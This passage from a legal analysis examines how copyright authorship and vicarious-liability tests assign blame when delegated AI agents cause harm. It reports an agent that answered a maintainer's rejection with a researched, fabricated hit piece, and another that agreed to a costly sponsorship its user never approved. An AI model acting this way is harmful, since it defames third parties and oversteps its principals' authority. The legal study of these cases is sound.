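# Control-based tests for assigning blame when delegated AI agents cause harm

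## Loose instructions and the meanings of control

Courts use control-based tests to decide who is responsible for an act, based on how much control each party had over it. Copyright law, employment law, criminal law and the law of war each contain such a test. Judges and legislators developed these tests for people and for tools that do nothing until somebody uses them, and AI agents fit neither description well. An AI agent is a software system that pursues a goal over many steps, choosing and using tools such as email, a web browser or program code without anyone approving each step. The person who starts it often gives it only a loose instruction, which states a goal and leaves the means to the agent. If the agent then pursues the goal in a harmful way, someone has to decide whose act that was.

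In February 2026, an AI agent published an attack on Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a plotting library for the programming language Python with about 130 million downloads a month. Matplotlib's maintainers review changes proposed by outsiders, and they require a human to take part in any new contribution and show an understanding of it. An account called MJ Rathbun proposed a small speed improvement that was clearly AI-generated, as Willison (2026) noted when the story broke, and Shambaugh closed the proposal. The account belonged to an agent running on OpenClaw, free software that people use to operate AI agents on their own computers. According to Shambaugh's series of four blog posts, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the agent then searched through his past contributions and personal information and published a piece of about 1,100 words on its public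 blog. The piece accused him of prejudice, insecurity and hypocrisy, and included invented details.

The agent's operator came forward anonymously about six days later. In the statement that Shambaugh reproduces, the operator says the agent's main assignment was to find and fix bugs in science-related open-source software and submit the fixes. The operator had also told the agent to blog often about its work and to manage its own reminders for checking and answering messages. When the agent reported a maintainer's comment, the operator usually replied "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denies ordering the attack and admits not reading it before publication. (One sentence of the statement reads "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", but it stands between two denials and has probably lost a "not".) After the post drew criticism, the operator's only guidance was "you should act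 more professional".

No outsider can check this account. Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without the operator's instruction, review or approval, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human was posing as an AI. Shambaugh found from activity records that the agent's account was active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and that the attack appeared eight hours into that period. This pattern is the best evidence that the agent acted on its own, because it fits unattended software, but it does not rule out a single message from the operator.

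The harm was to Shambaugh's reputation. About a quarter of the online comments that Shambaugh saw sided with the agent, mostly where people had linked directly to its post. Shambaugh also worried that an AI system screening future job applications would find the post and repeat it. Shambaugh contained the damage with a quick public rebuttal, which a less prepared target might not have managed.

### From a goal to a step nobody chose

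A chatbot gives one answer to one prompt, and the user decides what to do with it, whereas an agent works in a loop. As Yao (2026) describes it in *Acting with AI*, the agent breaks the user's instruction into subgoals, picks a tool, runs it, evaluates the result and, if necessary, revises the subgoals before picking the next tool. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) gives an example from scientific computing. An agent told to rescue a failed physics simulation can read the error output, change the run's settings and resubmit the job. The scientist who asked for the rescue may not have chosen any of the new settings.

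MJ Rathbun's attack came out of the same kind of loop. The agent turned "Fix bugs in scientific software" into smaller jobs: find a project, write a change, submit it and watch for replies. It treated Shambaugh's refusal as another result to evaluate. By then it had standing orders to respond and to blog, and a configuration file, SOUL.md, that described its personality and included the line "Don't stand down". Everything it did next used tools the operator had provided. In Yao's terms, the human controlled the "what" and the agent controlled the "how".

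The same division can hurt the user. In a case Yao takes from the *New York Times*, Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Overnight the agent negotiated with a Swiss businessman and agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. Heyneman had authorised the goal but had never seen the price. He eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

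Writing better instructions only partly solves the problem of loose ones. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (Gabison and Xian, 2025) points out that anticipating every situation would take an impossible amount of work. An agent's behaviour can also differ from one run to the next even when the prompt is the same. Scale adds to the problem. When an agent distributes a single task across thousands of subagents, no human can easily reconstruct the chain of decisions, according to Jordi Weinstock of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, who is quoted in *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026). Still, the difficulty of writing complete instructions does not excuse every gap. MJ Rathbun's operator could have written a one-line rule requiring the operator's approval for each blog post.

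### Who can answer for an agent

Three parties may have had some control over the agent. The developer builds the model or the agent, the deployer configures it and puts it into service, and the user gives it a task. The injured third party, here Shambaugh, may have had no dealings with any of them. One person can fill several roles, and MJ Rathbun's operator was both deployer and user. The developers included the makers of OpenClaw and several model companies. The operator switched among these companies' models so that no single company saw everything the agent was doing.

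AI systems are not legal persons, so a victim cannot sue one and a criminal court cannot punish one. An AI agent is also not an "agent" under agency law, which uses the word for someone who acts for another person, the principal. That relationship needs the consent of both sides, and Gabison and Xian argue that current AI agents cannot give it. When an agent fails, the response therefore "happens around the system", as *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* puts it. Shambaugh, for instance, asked the operator to shut MJ Rathbun down. Some legislators have also stopped defendants from simply blaming the machine. Yao cites a Californian statute, AB 316, which bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from pleading its autonomous operation as a defence in itself.

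Responsibility has to fall on a person or an organisation, but sometimes nobody can identify one. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) observes that an agent may keep running after its owner dies, or its owner may hide behind anonymous shell companies. The operator in the Shambaugh case came forward voluntarily but never gave a name. This problem of tracing and enforcement would remain even if everyone agreed that operators are liable.

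### Four questions about blame

"Who is to blame?" can be a question about credit, compensation, punishment or moral fault, and the answer may be a different person in each case. Credit concerns authorship, such as whose work the speed improvement would have been if matplotlib had accepted it. Compensation concerns who pays for the harm, and the law sometimes makes people pay even though they did nothing wrong, as when an employer covers the damage an employee has done. Serious criminal punishment usually requires mens rea, a guilty state of mind such as intent, knowledge or recklessness. Moral fault doesn't depend on any of these, so one can reproach the operator for leaving the agent running for six days after the attack without thinking it was a crime.

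Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, complain that debates about AI rarely distinguish the senses of "responsibility", although the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart had separated several by 1968. Their own division differs from Hart's and separates culpability, meaning blame for wrongdoing, from duties to explain one's conduct and to prevent harm in advance. They also warn that people who can regularly escape culpability have less reason to take care, and that victims are then less likely to receive compensation. A poor legal rule on culpability can therefore weaken prevention, even though the two are separate questions.

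### Five things called control

"Control" is just as ambiguous. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) ask what sort of control people need over such systems so that human responsibility does not "evaporate". At least five meanings of the word are in use.

Control over means is the power to decide how a task is carried out, as opposed to what it should achieve. MJ Rathbun's operator had a little of this control because they chose the command-line tool, the blog software and the system of reminders. According to the operator, it did not extend to the wording of the attack.

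A right to control is the power to direct the work, whether or not anyone uses it. An employer who never reads a clerk's letters can still dictate them. The operator had this power in full but in daily practice left the agent to act on its own. Even the instruction "You respond, dont ask me" is a direction about how to work.

Whether someone could have stopped an act depends on what they knew at the time and what they were able to shut off. The operator could have sent a message or switched the agent off at any point during the 59 hours, but would have needed to know this particular post was coming to stop it. A model company could have cut off only its own model. Shambaugh stresses that no central party can shut down OpenClaw agents, because they run on private computers all over the world.

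One person dominates another's will by using threats, deception or authority to make the other carry out the first person's decision. It is hard to say what this would mean for software, since nobody has to threaten an agent to make it obey, and it may have no will to overcome. But whoever writes an agent's personality file shapes its choices more thoroughly than a threat shapes a person's. In MJ Rathbun's case, even that influence was hard to trace to the operator, because the agent could edit the file and the operator did not know when "Don't stand down" had been added.

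Finally, a person may have been able to prevent the harm through earlier choices about whether to run the agent, what to connect it to and which actions should wait for approval. Someone can have had this ability even if they had lost every other kind of control by the time the harm occurred. Both the operator and the developers had some of this ability. The operator also had the right to direct the work, but did not control the choice of means. A court that asks whether the operator controlled the attack therefore needs to specify which kind of control it means.

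### The responsibility gap

The best-known argument that nobody may be responsible for what a machine does predates today's agents. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts from the premise that people are responsible only for what they control, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose among alternatives. For an ordinary machine, the operating manual determines who has control. The operator can learn from it what the machine will do, so control passes from the manufacturer to the operator. Even a candle has an implicit manual, so the person who lit it is responsible if it burns the house down in normal use, but the manufacturer is responsible if it explodes.

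A machine that learns while it works has no such manual. Matthias imagines an adaptive lift that leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, with costly results. The lift has changed its own parameters to suit the traffic, so the manufacturer could not have predicted the failure. Better engineering would not solve this, because a system that learns by trial and error has to make errors. Matthias concludes that for a growing class of machine actions, nobody has enough control to be fairly held responsible. Society can either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or face a "responsibility gap".

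*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) extends the argument to AI agents because users, developers and deployers all lack complete control over what an agent does. But complete control is a very demanding standard. No employer has it over an employee, yet employers are still liable. A related weakness of Matthias's own version is that it treats moral responsibility and legal liability together. It may be unjust to condemn the lift's manufacturer, but it could still be right to make it pay. In a footnote, Matthias allows that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without adequate warning of the dangers.

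That concession is close to the reply in *Artificial agents* (Veluwenkamp and Hindriks 2024), which denies that responsibility gaps exist. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks argue partly from the definition of a gap as a situation in which blame is fitting but nobody can be blamed. If blame is fitting, there is a reason to assign it, but there can be no reason to do the impossible, so no such situation can exist. This shows at most that the definition is faulty, and it does not help a victim. Their point about indirect blame is stronger. A drunk driver may have no real control at the moment of the crash but is still to blame because they chose to drive. Similarly, engineers may be to blame for a crash that a self-driving car causes years after their negligent work. If everyone involved took proper care, the harm was an accident, so no blame is missing. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks think a "control gap"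 remains: the machine has less moral control than it should have, or should at least imitate, and the people behind it have a duty to correct this.

Indirect blame fits MJ Rathbun's operator well because the operator gave an agent a public blog and told it not to ask. It fits the model companies less well because each supplied one of several interchangeable parts. Ordinary people seem to reason similarly. In experiments reported in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants still tended to hold humans causally responsible when an AI had worked out the means and carried them out. These results are evidence of how people judge, but they don't establish whether those judgments are fair.

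The reply does not resolve the legal problem. In law, an accountability gap is a harm for which the rules hold no one responsible, although someone would have been responsible if a human had done the same act. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks object to comparing machines with competent adults when assessing moral blame, and suggest that a young child is often the better comparison. For compensation, however, the comparison with an adult is the useful one. A false accusation does the same damage whether an employee or an AI agent writes it. If the victim could recover compensation only when an employee wrote it, a principal could avoid liability by replacing the employee with an agent.

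Whether such gaps arise depends on which kind of control a court requires, and this differs across four existing tests. Copyright's authorship test treats the person who controlled the expression in a work as its author. Vicarious liability makes an employer liable for an employee's wrongs at work because the employer has the right to control how the employee does the job. The instrument rule treats a person who acts through a tool or an innocent agent (someone not guilty of the crime) as having done the act personally. Command responsibility makes superiors liable for crimes by their subordinates that they had the power to prevent or punish but did not.

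## Authorship: control over the expression

Officials at the U.S. Copyright Office have had to decide, picture by picture, how much a person controls by giving instructions to an AI system, and they have written down their reasons. Those reasons can inform rules about harm, even though copyright's test is about credit.

American copyright protects a work's expression, meaning its particular words, lines or sounds, but leaves its ideas free for anyone to use. The author is the person who originates that expression. It is usually obvious who that is, but courts shaped the test in cases where one person had the idea and someone or something else did part of the making.

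### People who direct the work of others

In 1882 the photographer Napoleon Sarony took a portrait of Oscar Wilde, and a lithography company sold copies without permission. The company argued that a photograph is a mechanical record with no author. In *Burrow-Giles v. Sarony* (1884) the Supreme Court disagreed, because Sarony had posed Wilde, arranged the costume, draperies and light, and drawn out the facial expression he wanted. The Court defined an author as "he to whom anything owes its origin". A law review article claims that assistants staged the scene and worked the camera, but the U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) notes that the Court never considered this.

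A century later the Court heard a copyright dispute between a client who had the idea and the artist who carried it out. The Community for Creative Non-Violence (CCNV), a Washington group that campaigned for homeless people, wanted a sculpture of a homeless family on a steam grate, arranged like a nativity scene. It hired the sculptor James Earl Reid, and its members visited him and made suggestions. In *CCNV v. Reid* (1989) the Court said that the author is generally the person who "translates an idea into a fixed, tangible expression", and that was Reid. An employer would have counted as the author of an employee's sculpture, but the Court applied factors from employment law and found that Reid was an independent contractor. It left open whether CCNV might be a joint author.

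Someone who directs others in enough detail can be an author without touching the work. Alexander Lindsay planned the filming of the Titanic wreck for an expedition in 1996. By his own account, he drew storyboards, designed the lighting, told the camera crew each day which angles to shoot and reviewed the footage, but he never dived to the wreck. In *Lindsay v. Titanic* (1999), a federal judge in New York let his claim go ahead, reasoning that he could be the author if the film reproduced his own conception of it. The ruling was preliminary and assumed Lindsay's account was true. An appeals court had reasoned similarly in 1991 about a man who assembled a map and told a printer exactly how to prepare it. It added that the work of the person following the instructions must be "rote or mechanical transcription". By contrast, a woman who told programmers what her company's software should do,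 but wrote none of the code, was not an author.

*Aalmuhammed v. Lee* (2000) is harder to fit in. Jefri Aalmuhammed, a consultant on Spike Lee's film *Malcolm X*, had directed actors on the set, written at least two scenes and edited parts of the film. The appeals court accepted that these contributions were substantial but refused to call him a co-author, because Lee could accept or reject any of them. Control here meant having the final say, but a client who commissions a sculpture also has that, because the client can refuse to accept the work. The two cases are compatible if the final say decides authorship only among people who have each supplied some expression.

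### Ideas and expression, ends and means

The distinction between idea and expression roughly matches the distinction between ends and means. CCNV's members chose an end, the homeless family on the grate, and Reid decided how the figures would look. Lindsay, if his complaint was accurate, chose the end and most of the means, leaving the crew little to do beyond operating the equipment. A person who types a prompt into an AI system usually resembles CCNV more than Lindsay. In the U.S. Copyright Office's example, someone asks for a poem about copyright law in Shakespeare's style, and the system determines the rhymes, the structure and the words of each line.

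Where the line falls depends on how closely one looks. A patron who wants a portrait sees soft light from the left as a means, but the assistant who has to place the lamp sees it as an end. Judge Learned Hand wrote in 1930 that "nobody has ever been able to fix that boundary", and courts have since decided cases without fixing it.

Copyright covers only choices that show in the finished work, so it doesn't matter how a painter got the paint. A test based on authorship can therefore also miss an agent's harmful means, which may leave no trace in its output. MJ Rathbun's search through Shambaugh's personal information was part of what made the episode objectionable, but the test would not cover it because the search was not expression.

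### What a prompt controls

The U.S. Copyright Office's report *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) applies the test to generative AI. It concludes that, with the technology generally available at the time, prompts alone do not give users enough control to make them the output's authors.

The main reason is that the system fills in whatever the prompt leaves out. US Copyright Office officials asked an image generator for a cat in glasses and a robe, reading the Sunday newspaper and smoking a pipe. According to the Copyright Alliance's *Summary of the USCO Copyright and AI Report; Part 2*, the picture also contained many details nobody had specified, including the cat's breed, size, pose and expression, clothes under the robe and a stray human hand. A year later, the Office's lawyers added examples from the image generator Midjourney. The prompt "celadon owl pitcher" had produced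 twelve quite different pitchers, and Midjourney warned in its documentation that a user who asked for a party with no cake would probably get a cake.

The Office compares the prompter to someone who commissions an artist. A collector who gives general directions and turns down several attempts before accepting one does not become the painter. In the Office's view, repeated prompting does not change this because it is only "re-rolling the dice". The argument is based on the prompter's lack of control, not on the unpredictability of the result. Jackson Pollock could not foresee where every drop of paint would land, but he was still mainly responsible for turning his idea into a picture.

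The Office said that "a different conclusion may be called for" if technology advanced to the point where prompts closely controlled the expression, without the system filling in missing details. Image models have since moved in that direction. The Office's lawyers acknowledge that models released in early 2025 offer some ability to edit a picture step by step in plain English, whereas a Midjourney user in 2022 could only accept a whole picture or reject it and try again.

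Better tools weaken the point about dice more than the point about gaps. A system that follows instructions exactly still has to decide whatever they leave out, and people use AI agents largely to avoid spelling things out. The operator who typed "you respond, dont ask me" would have been no closer to authorship even if the agent had been perfectly obedient.

People can also gain control before or after the prompt. *Assessing Human Authorship in AI-Generated Works* (Ladhani, 2026) compares the Office's decisions on six AI-assisted works. Kris Kashtanova gave the system a hand-drawn illustration and was able to register *Rose Enigma* because the drawing's lines remained visible in the output. Ankit Sahni gave a system one of his photographs and a Van Gogh painting to imitate, but the Office refused registration because it could not separate his contribution from the program's. Kent Kiersey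 started without a drawing or photograph, but he erased and adjusted parts of a generated image, and the Office accepted that his selection and arrangement were creative.

These registrations cover only the human part. For the comic book *Zarya of the Dawn*, the Office registered Kashtanova's text and the arrangement of words and pictures, but not the pictures themselves. Authorship can be divided this way because the public can use the unprotected part and leave the rest. It is less clear how blame for harm could be divided. If MJ Rathbun's operator were responsible for the standing order to blog but not for the accusations in the post, Shambaugh would have a claim against the operator only for the part of the act that did not harm him.

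### Thaler and Allen

Two lawsuits have tested the Office's position. Stephen Thaler applied to register *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*, a picture that he said his AI program, the Creativity Machine, had produced autonomously. He named the program as the author and claimed the copyright as the program's owner, comparing himself to an employer. The Office refused in 2019, and the courts upheld the refusal. In 2025 the federal appeals court in Washington held that the Copyright Act requires a human author. It noted that a copyright normally lasts for the author's life plus 70 years and that some rights pass to the author's widow, widower or children, neither of which makes sense for a machine.

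The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on March 2, 2026 (Mills, 2026, *Supreme Court Lets Stand Ruling That Bars AI Copyright*). Ladhani calls this "a final nail in the coffin", which is true of Thaler's application but less so of the wider question. The Court does not endorse a ruling by declining to review it. Because Thaler had said that the program worked autonomously, no court had to decide how much control a human prompter would need to count as the author.

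Jason Allen's case raises that question. In 2022 his picture *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial* won a prize at the Colorado State Fair. Allen says he entered prompts into Midjourney at least 624 times. Each time the program produced four images, and he eventually picked one, asked for variations on it and chose among those. He then retouched the result in Photoshop and enlarged it with other software. The Copyright Office was willing to consider registering Allen's own edits if he disclaimed the Midjourney image. He declined and sued in September 2024.

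Allen argues that his prompts set the scene, tone, colours and composition, so the picture expresses his own conception, much as Sarony's photograph expressed Sarony's. He says that chance does not rule out authorship and that an artist may adopt an accident. He relies on a 1951 decision in which a court remarked that a copyist whose hand jumps at a clap of thunder may claim the resulting variation. He also accuses the Office of turning its head's 1965 "musings" into a legal requirement.

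The U.S. Copyright Office replies that prompts of the kind Allen describes are ideas, and that copyright does not reward effort. It reads the 1951 case as letting people claim authorship of their own accidents, and says nearly everything in the Midjourney image came instead from random noise and a trained model. It also argues that Allen's hundreds of attempts are evidence against his control, since someone who controlled the image would not have needed so many to get an acceptable one.

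That last argument seems weak, because a photographer may take hundreds of frames to get one good portrait and is still its author. The Office has a stronger argument in the photographer's other choices, such as pose and lighting, for which it finds no equivalent in Allen's description. Its evidence about Midjourney comes mostly from other people's short prompts, partly because Allen refused to reveal his own, saying it would be like explaining a magic trick.

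The law firm McBrayer expected a ruling in the second or third quarter of 2026. The case was still undecided on July 7, when Romano Law's *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* (2026) appeared, and seems to have remained so through early December. The ruling may be narrow. The Office contends that the judge should overturn its decision only if it was arbitrary or unlawful, and that it could refuse registration simply because Allen would not disclaim the machine-made part. A judge who accepted both points could rule against Allen without deciding whether more detailed prompts might ever be enough.

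### Chinese courts and iterative prompting

Courts in China have been more willing to recognise prompters as authors. In *Li v. Liu* (2023), a man had used the image generator Stable Diffusion to make a portrait of a young woman, and a blogger used the portrait to illustrate a poem. The Beijing Internet Court held that the man was the author because his choices reflected his own aesthetic judgement. He had chosen the prompts and their order, set the parameters, and adjusted them after seeing earlier results. The court treated the model as a tool and ordered the blogger to apologise and pay 500 yuan, about $70. A court in Changshu later protected a Midjourney picture of a heart-shaped structure. The person who made the picture had revised the prompts repeatedly and then edited the image in Photoshop.

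Repetition does not always succeed in China either. A court in Zhangjiagang refused to protect pictures of children's chairs, partly because the claimant could not reproduce the process that led to them.

The Chinese and American authorities agree that the author must be human, but disagree about whether a person's choices must determine the result or only influence it. The Chinese standard would recognize many more AI users as authors, but it still depends on a record of successive choices. MJ Rathbun's operator, who gave a few standing orders and did not read the post, would have a weak claim to authorship under either standard.

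### Whether a prompter answers for a defamatory picture

Suppose a user asks an image generator for a picture of a local politician taking a bribe, knowing it never happened, and posts the result online. In the Copyright Office's view, the user is not the picture's author. But that would be no defence to a defamation claim, which depends on publication, meaning communication of the statement to someone else. Under the common law, a person who repeats someone else's libel is generally liable as if they had made it up. American claimants usually also have to show fault, which means at least carelessness about the truth, and this user was plainly at fault because they knew the picture was false.

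A user who needed 600 attempts to get a convincing likeness of the politician would have no stronger claim to the copyright under the Office's reasoning, but those attempts would be strong evidence that the user meant to produce a false picture. Copyright law itself does not use authorship to decide fault, since someone who copies a protected photograph infringes its copyright without having originated any of it.

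In *Generative AI entails a credit–blame asymmetry* (2023), Sebastian Porsdam Mann, Brian Earp and colleagues made a general case for judging credit and blame separately. They argue that people deserve credit for a good result when their effort or skill contributed to it. Generative AI lets a user produce a good text with little of either, so the user earns less credit for it. Blame does not require effort or skill, so a user who carelessly spreads a false and harmful text may deserve full blame for it, even if the model wrote every word.

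Their argument establishes that users can be blamed for text they did not write, even though not having written it is a good reason to withhold praise. This asymmetry does not mean that someone is to blame for every bad output. A user who checked the text with reasonable care and missed an error was not careless. The argument is also about morality, and it does not match the law exactly. Allen's 624 rounds of prompting might earn him some credit by their standard, but American copyright law disregards effort.

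Agents make the problem harder because they can also publish what they generate. The user of an image generator normally sees the picture and decides whether to post it, and defamation law can make the user liable for that decision. MJ Rathbun's operator had delegated that decision too. To hold the operator liable as a publisher, a court would have to treat an unattended program's post as the operator's own statement.

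### Google's AI summaries in Munich

A German court has done something close to this with a company's AI system. LG München I (2026), decided by a regional court in Munich on May 28, 2026, concerned the AI-written summaries that Google shows above its search results. When someone entered the name of a publishing house, Google's autocomplete suggested adding the German word for "scam". The summary then stated that the publisher was known for dubious business practices, lured customers into unwanted subscriptions and was connected with certain other companies. There was no such connection, and the first source cited did not mention the publisher.

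Google argued that it only displayed information from other websites, and that a search engine is liable only if it fails to act after being told of an obvious violation. The court rejected this and treated the summaries as Google's own statements, because they presented the material in their own words and structure and contained claims that appeared in none of the linked pages. Google had introduced the AI system, and only Google could influence how it operated. Google could also have compared the summaries with their sources, but didn't, even after the publisher complained. The fact that readers could click on the links and discover the error did not excuse Google.

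The court also reasoned that victims would otherwise face a gap in protection. The publisher could not sue the owners of the linked websites, who had never made the false claims. If Google had to act only on obvious violations, nobody would have to withdraw a claim that only careful checking could show to be false.

Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, describes the summaries as "authorship rather than retrieval" and says that the Munich court "draws the line at control". But Google did not have the kind of control that makes someone an author, because no one there chose the words or knew about them before they appeared. Google controlled the system and had the chance to check its output, which belongs with the earlier choices that can prevent a harm. The summary would have no human author by the Copyright Office's standard, yet the court still held Google responsible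 for it.

The German doctrine behind this translates roughly as "making something one's own". A website operator who appears to readers to take responsibility for someone else's content is treated as having said it. The Copyright Office refused to let Allen claim a machine's output as his own. The two positions are consistent because a person who adopts an existing text adds nothing to its wording, and so has no claim to reward, but can still expose someone else to harm by presenting it to the public.

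The authorship test fits MJ Rathbun's operator less well than it fits Google. The operator set up the agent and its blog, and could have checked the posts, but did not control the models that wrote them. Readers of the blog also saw an AI agent's name and no sign of a person behind it, so they had little reason to think anyone was vouching for the contents.

There are further reasons for caution about the ruling. It is an interim injunction, which forbids Google to repeat the claims on pain of a fine of up to €250,000 per violation. German courts can grant such orders without proof of fault, but damages generally require intent or negligence, so the publisher has not shown that Google owes it any money. Google has said it will appeal, according to Security Management. The result also depends on the type of legal claim. Four days later, a Berlin court held that Google was not using a perfume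 maker's trademarks as its own when an AI summary mentioned them alongside cheaper imitations. SKW Schwarz's *KI Flash* (2026) attributes the difference partly to the Berlin summary staying close to its sources. In 2025, a Frankfurt court had accepted that Google could in principle be liable for a false summary, but the summary in that case was not false, according to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich*.

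### A missing author and a missing wrongdoer

By default, anyone may copy a work that has no author. If the court rules against Allen, he will lose the chance to charge people for copying the Midjourney image, but he will keep the picture and the prize. Copyright exists to encourage people to create, and the Copyright Office saw no need for extra rights to encourage the production of machine-made works. Some commenters disagreed and predicted that fewer such works would appear. Even if they are right, each member of the public would lose only a little.

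When no one is to blame for a harm, the victim bears the loss. Shambaugh did not choose to use the agent and gained nothing from it, but he would bear all the harm from the false accusations. A demanding standard of control does fairly little harm when it decides who gets credit, since its mistakes leave a few pictures free to use. If the same standard decided blame, its mistakes would leave serious losses with the people who had the least influence over the agent. Some harms are still nobody's fault, but a court cannot conclude that nobody should pay just because there is no author.

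The two inquiries also differ in who has the evidence. A person who claims authorship wants to prove their own control and has the records to do it. Allen's refusal to disclose his prompts hurt only his own case. A victim has to prove someone else's control, using instructions and logs that the other side holds and may prefer to keep private. Shambaugh knows what MJ Rathbun's operator told the agent only because the operator chose to disclose it.

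## Vicarious liability: the right to control how work is done

Employers regularly pay for harm they neither intended nor approved. If a delivery driver runs a red light and hits a cyclist, the cyclist can sue the driver's employer, even if the employer chose the driver carefully and had a strict rule about red lights. American lawyers call this *respondeat superior* (Latin for "let the master answer"), and it is the main form of vicarious liability. It looks promising for AI agents because the victim doesn't have to prove the employer did anything wrong.

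The cyclist does have to prove three other things: that the driver had the right sort of relationship with the employer, that the driver committed a wrong, and that the wrong was closely enough linked to the job. The wrong is usually a tort, a civil wrong such as negligence or defamation. Huberman's *A Theory of Vicarious Liability for Autonomous-Machine-Caused Harm* (2021) lists the usual reasons for making employers pay. Employers are more likely than their employees to have the money, they profit from the work, and they can insure against accidents and pass on the cost in their prices. Having to pay also encourages them to select and supervise their staff carefully. Most of these reasons apply equally to a company that uses an AI agent, but the three things the cyclist has to prove about the driver are all hard to prove about software.

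### Employees and independent contractors

A business is normally liable for the wrongs of its employees but not for those of independent contractors. If a plumber carelessly floods the flat below, the neighbour has a claim against the plumber, not against the customer who asked for a new tap. The traditional explanation is that an employer controls how the work is done, whereas a client only specifies the result.

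The Restatement (Second) of Agency, an influential 1958 summary of American law, expands this idea into ten factors in section 220. The first is how much control the employer has over the details of the work. Others are whether the worker runs a distinct business, how much skill the work takes, who supplies the tools and the workplace, how long the job lasts, and whether the pay is by the hour or by the job. The remaining factors are whether people in the area usually do such work under supervision, whether the work is part of the employer's regular business, whether the employer is in business at all, and what sort of relationship the two sides believe they are creating.

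Section 7.07 of the Restatement (Third) of Agency (2006) defines an employee as someone whose principal "controls or has the right to control the manner and means" of the work, whether or not the work is paid.

British courts have moved further away from control over means. In a 2012 case about abuse by teachers from a Catholic religious order, the UK Supreme Court observed that many employees have skills that nobody above them could direct. It said that control matters today because an employer can direct what an employee does, not how. *Barclays* (2020) concerned Gordon Bates, a self-employed doctor who examined job applicants for the bank. More than 100 applicants alleged that he had sexually assaulted them. The court held that the bank was not vicariously liable because Bates was in business on his own account. He had other patients, charged a fee for each report and could turn work down.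 In *BXB* (2023), the court listed control among the features that make an unpaid or informal role resemble employment, alongside payment, how integral the work is to the organisation, whether the organisation benefits, how it appoints and dismisses people, and whether the role belongs to a hierarchy.

A client can sometimes be liable for harm caused by a contractor. Some duties are non-delegable, which means that a person remains responsible for them even after handing over the task. For example, a school can be liable if an outside swimming teacher fails to look after its pupils. Clients may also be liable for contractors who do especially dangerous work, such as blasting. These exceptions might cover a hospital that let an AI agent adjust patients' medication. They would not help Shambaugh, because maintaining software and writing a blog are not dangerous in this sense.

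### Setting the goal and leaving the means

Yao compares a user who gives a loose instruction to the plumber's customer, because someone who asks an agent to "arrange a speaking slot" does not choose whom it contacts or what it offers them. *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026) similarly argues that a company whose agent screens job applicants by itself may lack the control that *respondeat superior* requires. *Operational Agency* (2026) goes further and argues that the doctrine fails for AI systems, because their autonomy weakens the principal's control and they cannot be agents in law anyway.

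These arguments mainly concern the control users exercise, but the American test also counts control they could exercise. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) therefore reaches the opposite conclusion, that a deployer who can configure, constrain and terminate an agent probably has enough control. This seems the better reading of section 7.07. A shipping company cannot steer a vessel from its head office, yet the captain is still its employee. MJ Rathbun's operator had a similar power but did not use it. The argument is weaker for a subscriber to a ready-made agent who cannot change most of its settings, although even a subscriber can usually give the agent more detailed orders or stop it.

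The economic factors also count against treating an AI agent as a contractor. Canadian courts ask whether a worker is acting "as a person in business on his own account". According to Huberman, they consider who provides the equipment, who hires any helpers, who bears the financial risk and who might profit. An AI agent may start subagents to help it, but the user or deployer pays for them. The agent has no business, equipment or profits of its own.

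Lior (2020), in *AI Entities as AI Agents*, concludes that AI systems meet most of the section 220 factors for employees. However, Lior quotes only five of the ten factors and appears to read one of them backwards by treating an AI system's specialised skills as a sign of employment. Courts usually take a high degree of skill as a sign that the worker is a contractor. Lior's conclusion is still plausible if the right to control carries the most weight. But the factors were meant to separate employees from people who run their own businesses, and an AI agent can work with as little supervision as a contractor yet be as economically dependent as an employee.

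### A wrong without a wrongdoer

Even if a court accepts that the user is like an employer, vicarious liability is derivative, so the employee must have committed a wrong before the employer can be liable for it. A machine owes nobody a legal duty, so it cannot breach one. Huberman observes that, on a traditional analysis, harm that cannot be traced to careless design or use is like harm from a natural event, for which nobody pays.

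When an AI agent publishes a false accusation, the obstacle to vicarious liability is that, on the traditional view, no wrong has occurred. The agent's lack of money is not an obstacle, since employees often cannot afford to pay damages either, which is one reason for making employers liable. Nor does it matter that nobody can sue the agent. In *Schubert v. August Schubert Wagon Company* (1928), New York's highest court allowed a woman to sue her husband's employer over his careless driving, although the law at the time did not let her sue her husband. He had still driven carelessly, and his personal immunity did not protect the employer.

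Victims can avoid this problem by suing the principal for its own negligence. Gabison and Xian describe two such claims, negligent selection and negligent supervision of an agent. They would treat an AI agent's bad choice of other agents to do part of a task mainly as the human's failure to supervise. Frankfurt Kurnit, an American law firm, discusses a Canadian case in which an airline's chatbot misinformed a customer about discounts for bereaved travellers. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and held the airline liable for failing to take reasonable care that its chatbot was accurate, without needing to find that the chatbot had done anything wrong.

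Such claims require the victim to show that the principal was careless, a burden that vicarious liability removes. This would be easy to show for MJ Rathbun's operator, who did not read the posts. It would be harder to show for a company whose agent caused harm despite thorough testing and monitoring, even though the company would have been liable if an equally well-trained employee had made the same mistake.

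### Detours and frolics

Employers are not liable for everything their employees do. An English judge said in 1834 that a master is not liable for a servant who is "going on a frolic of his own". If a driver leaves the route briefly to buy coffee, that is a detour, and the employer is still liable for an accident on the way, but taking the van to the seaside for the weekend is a frolic. Section 7.07 similarly excludes an independent course of conduct that the employee does not intend to serve any purpose of the employer.

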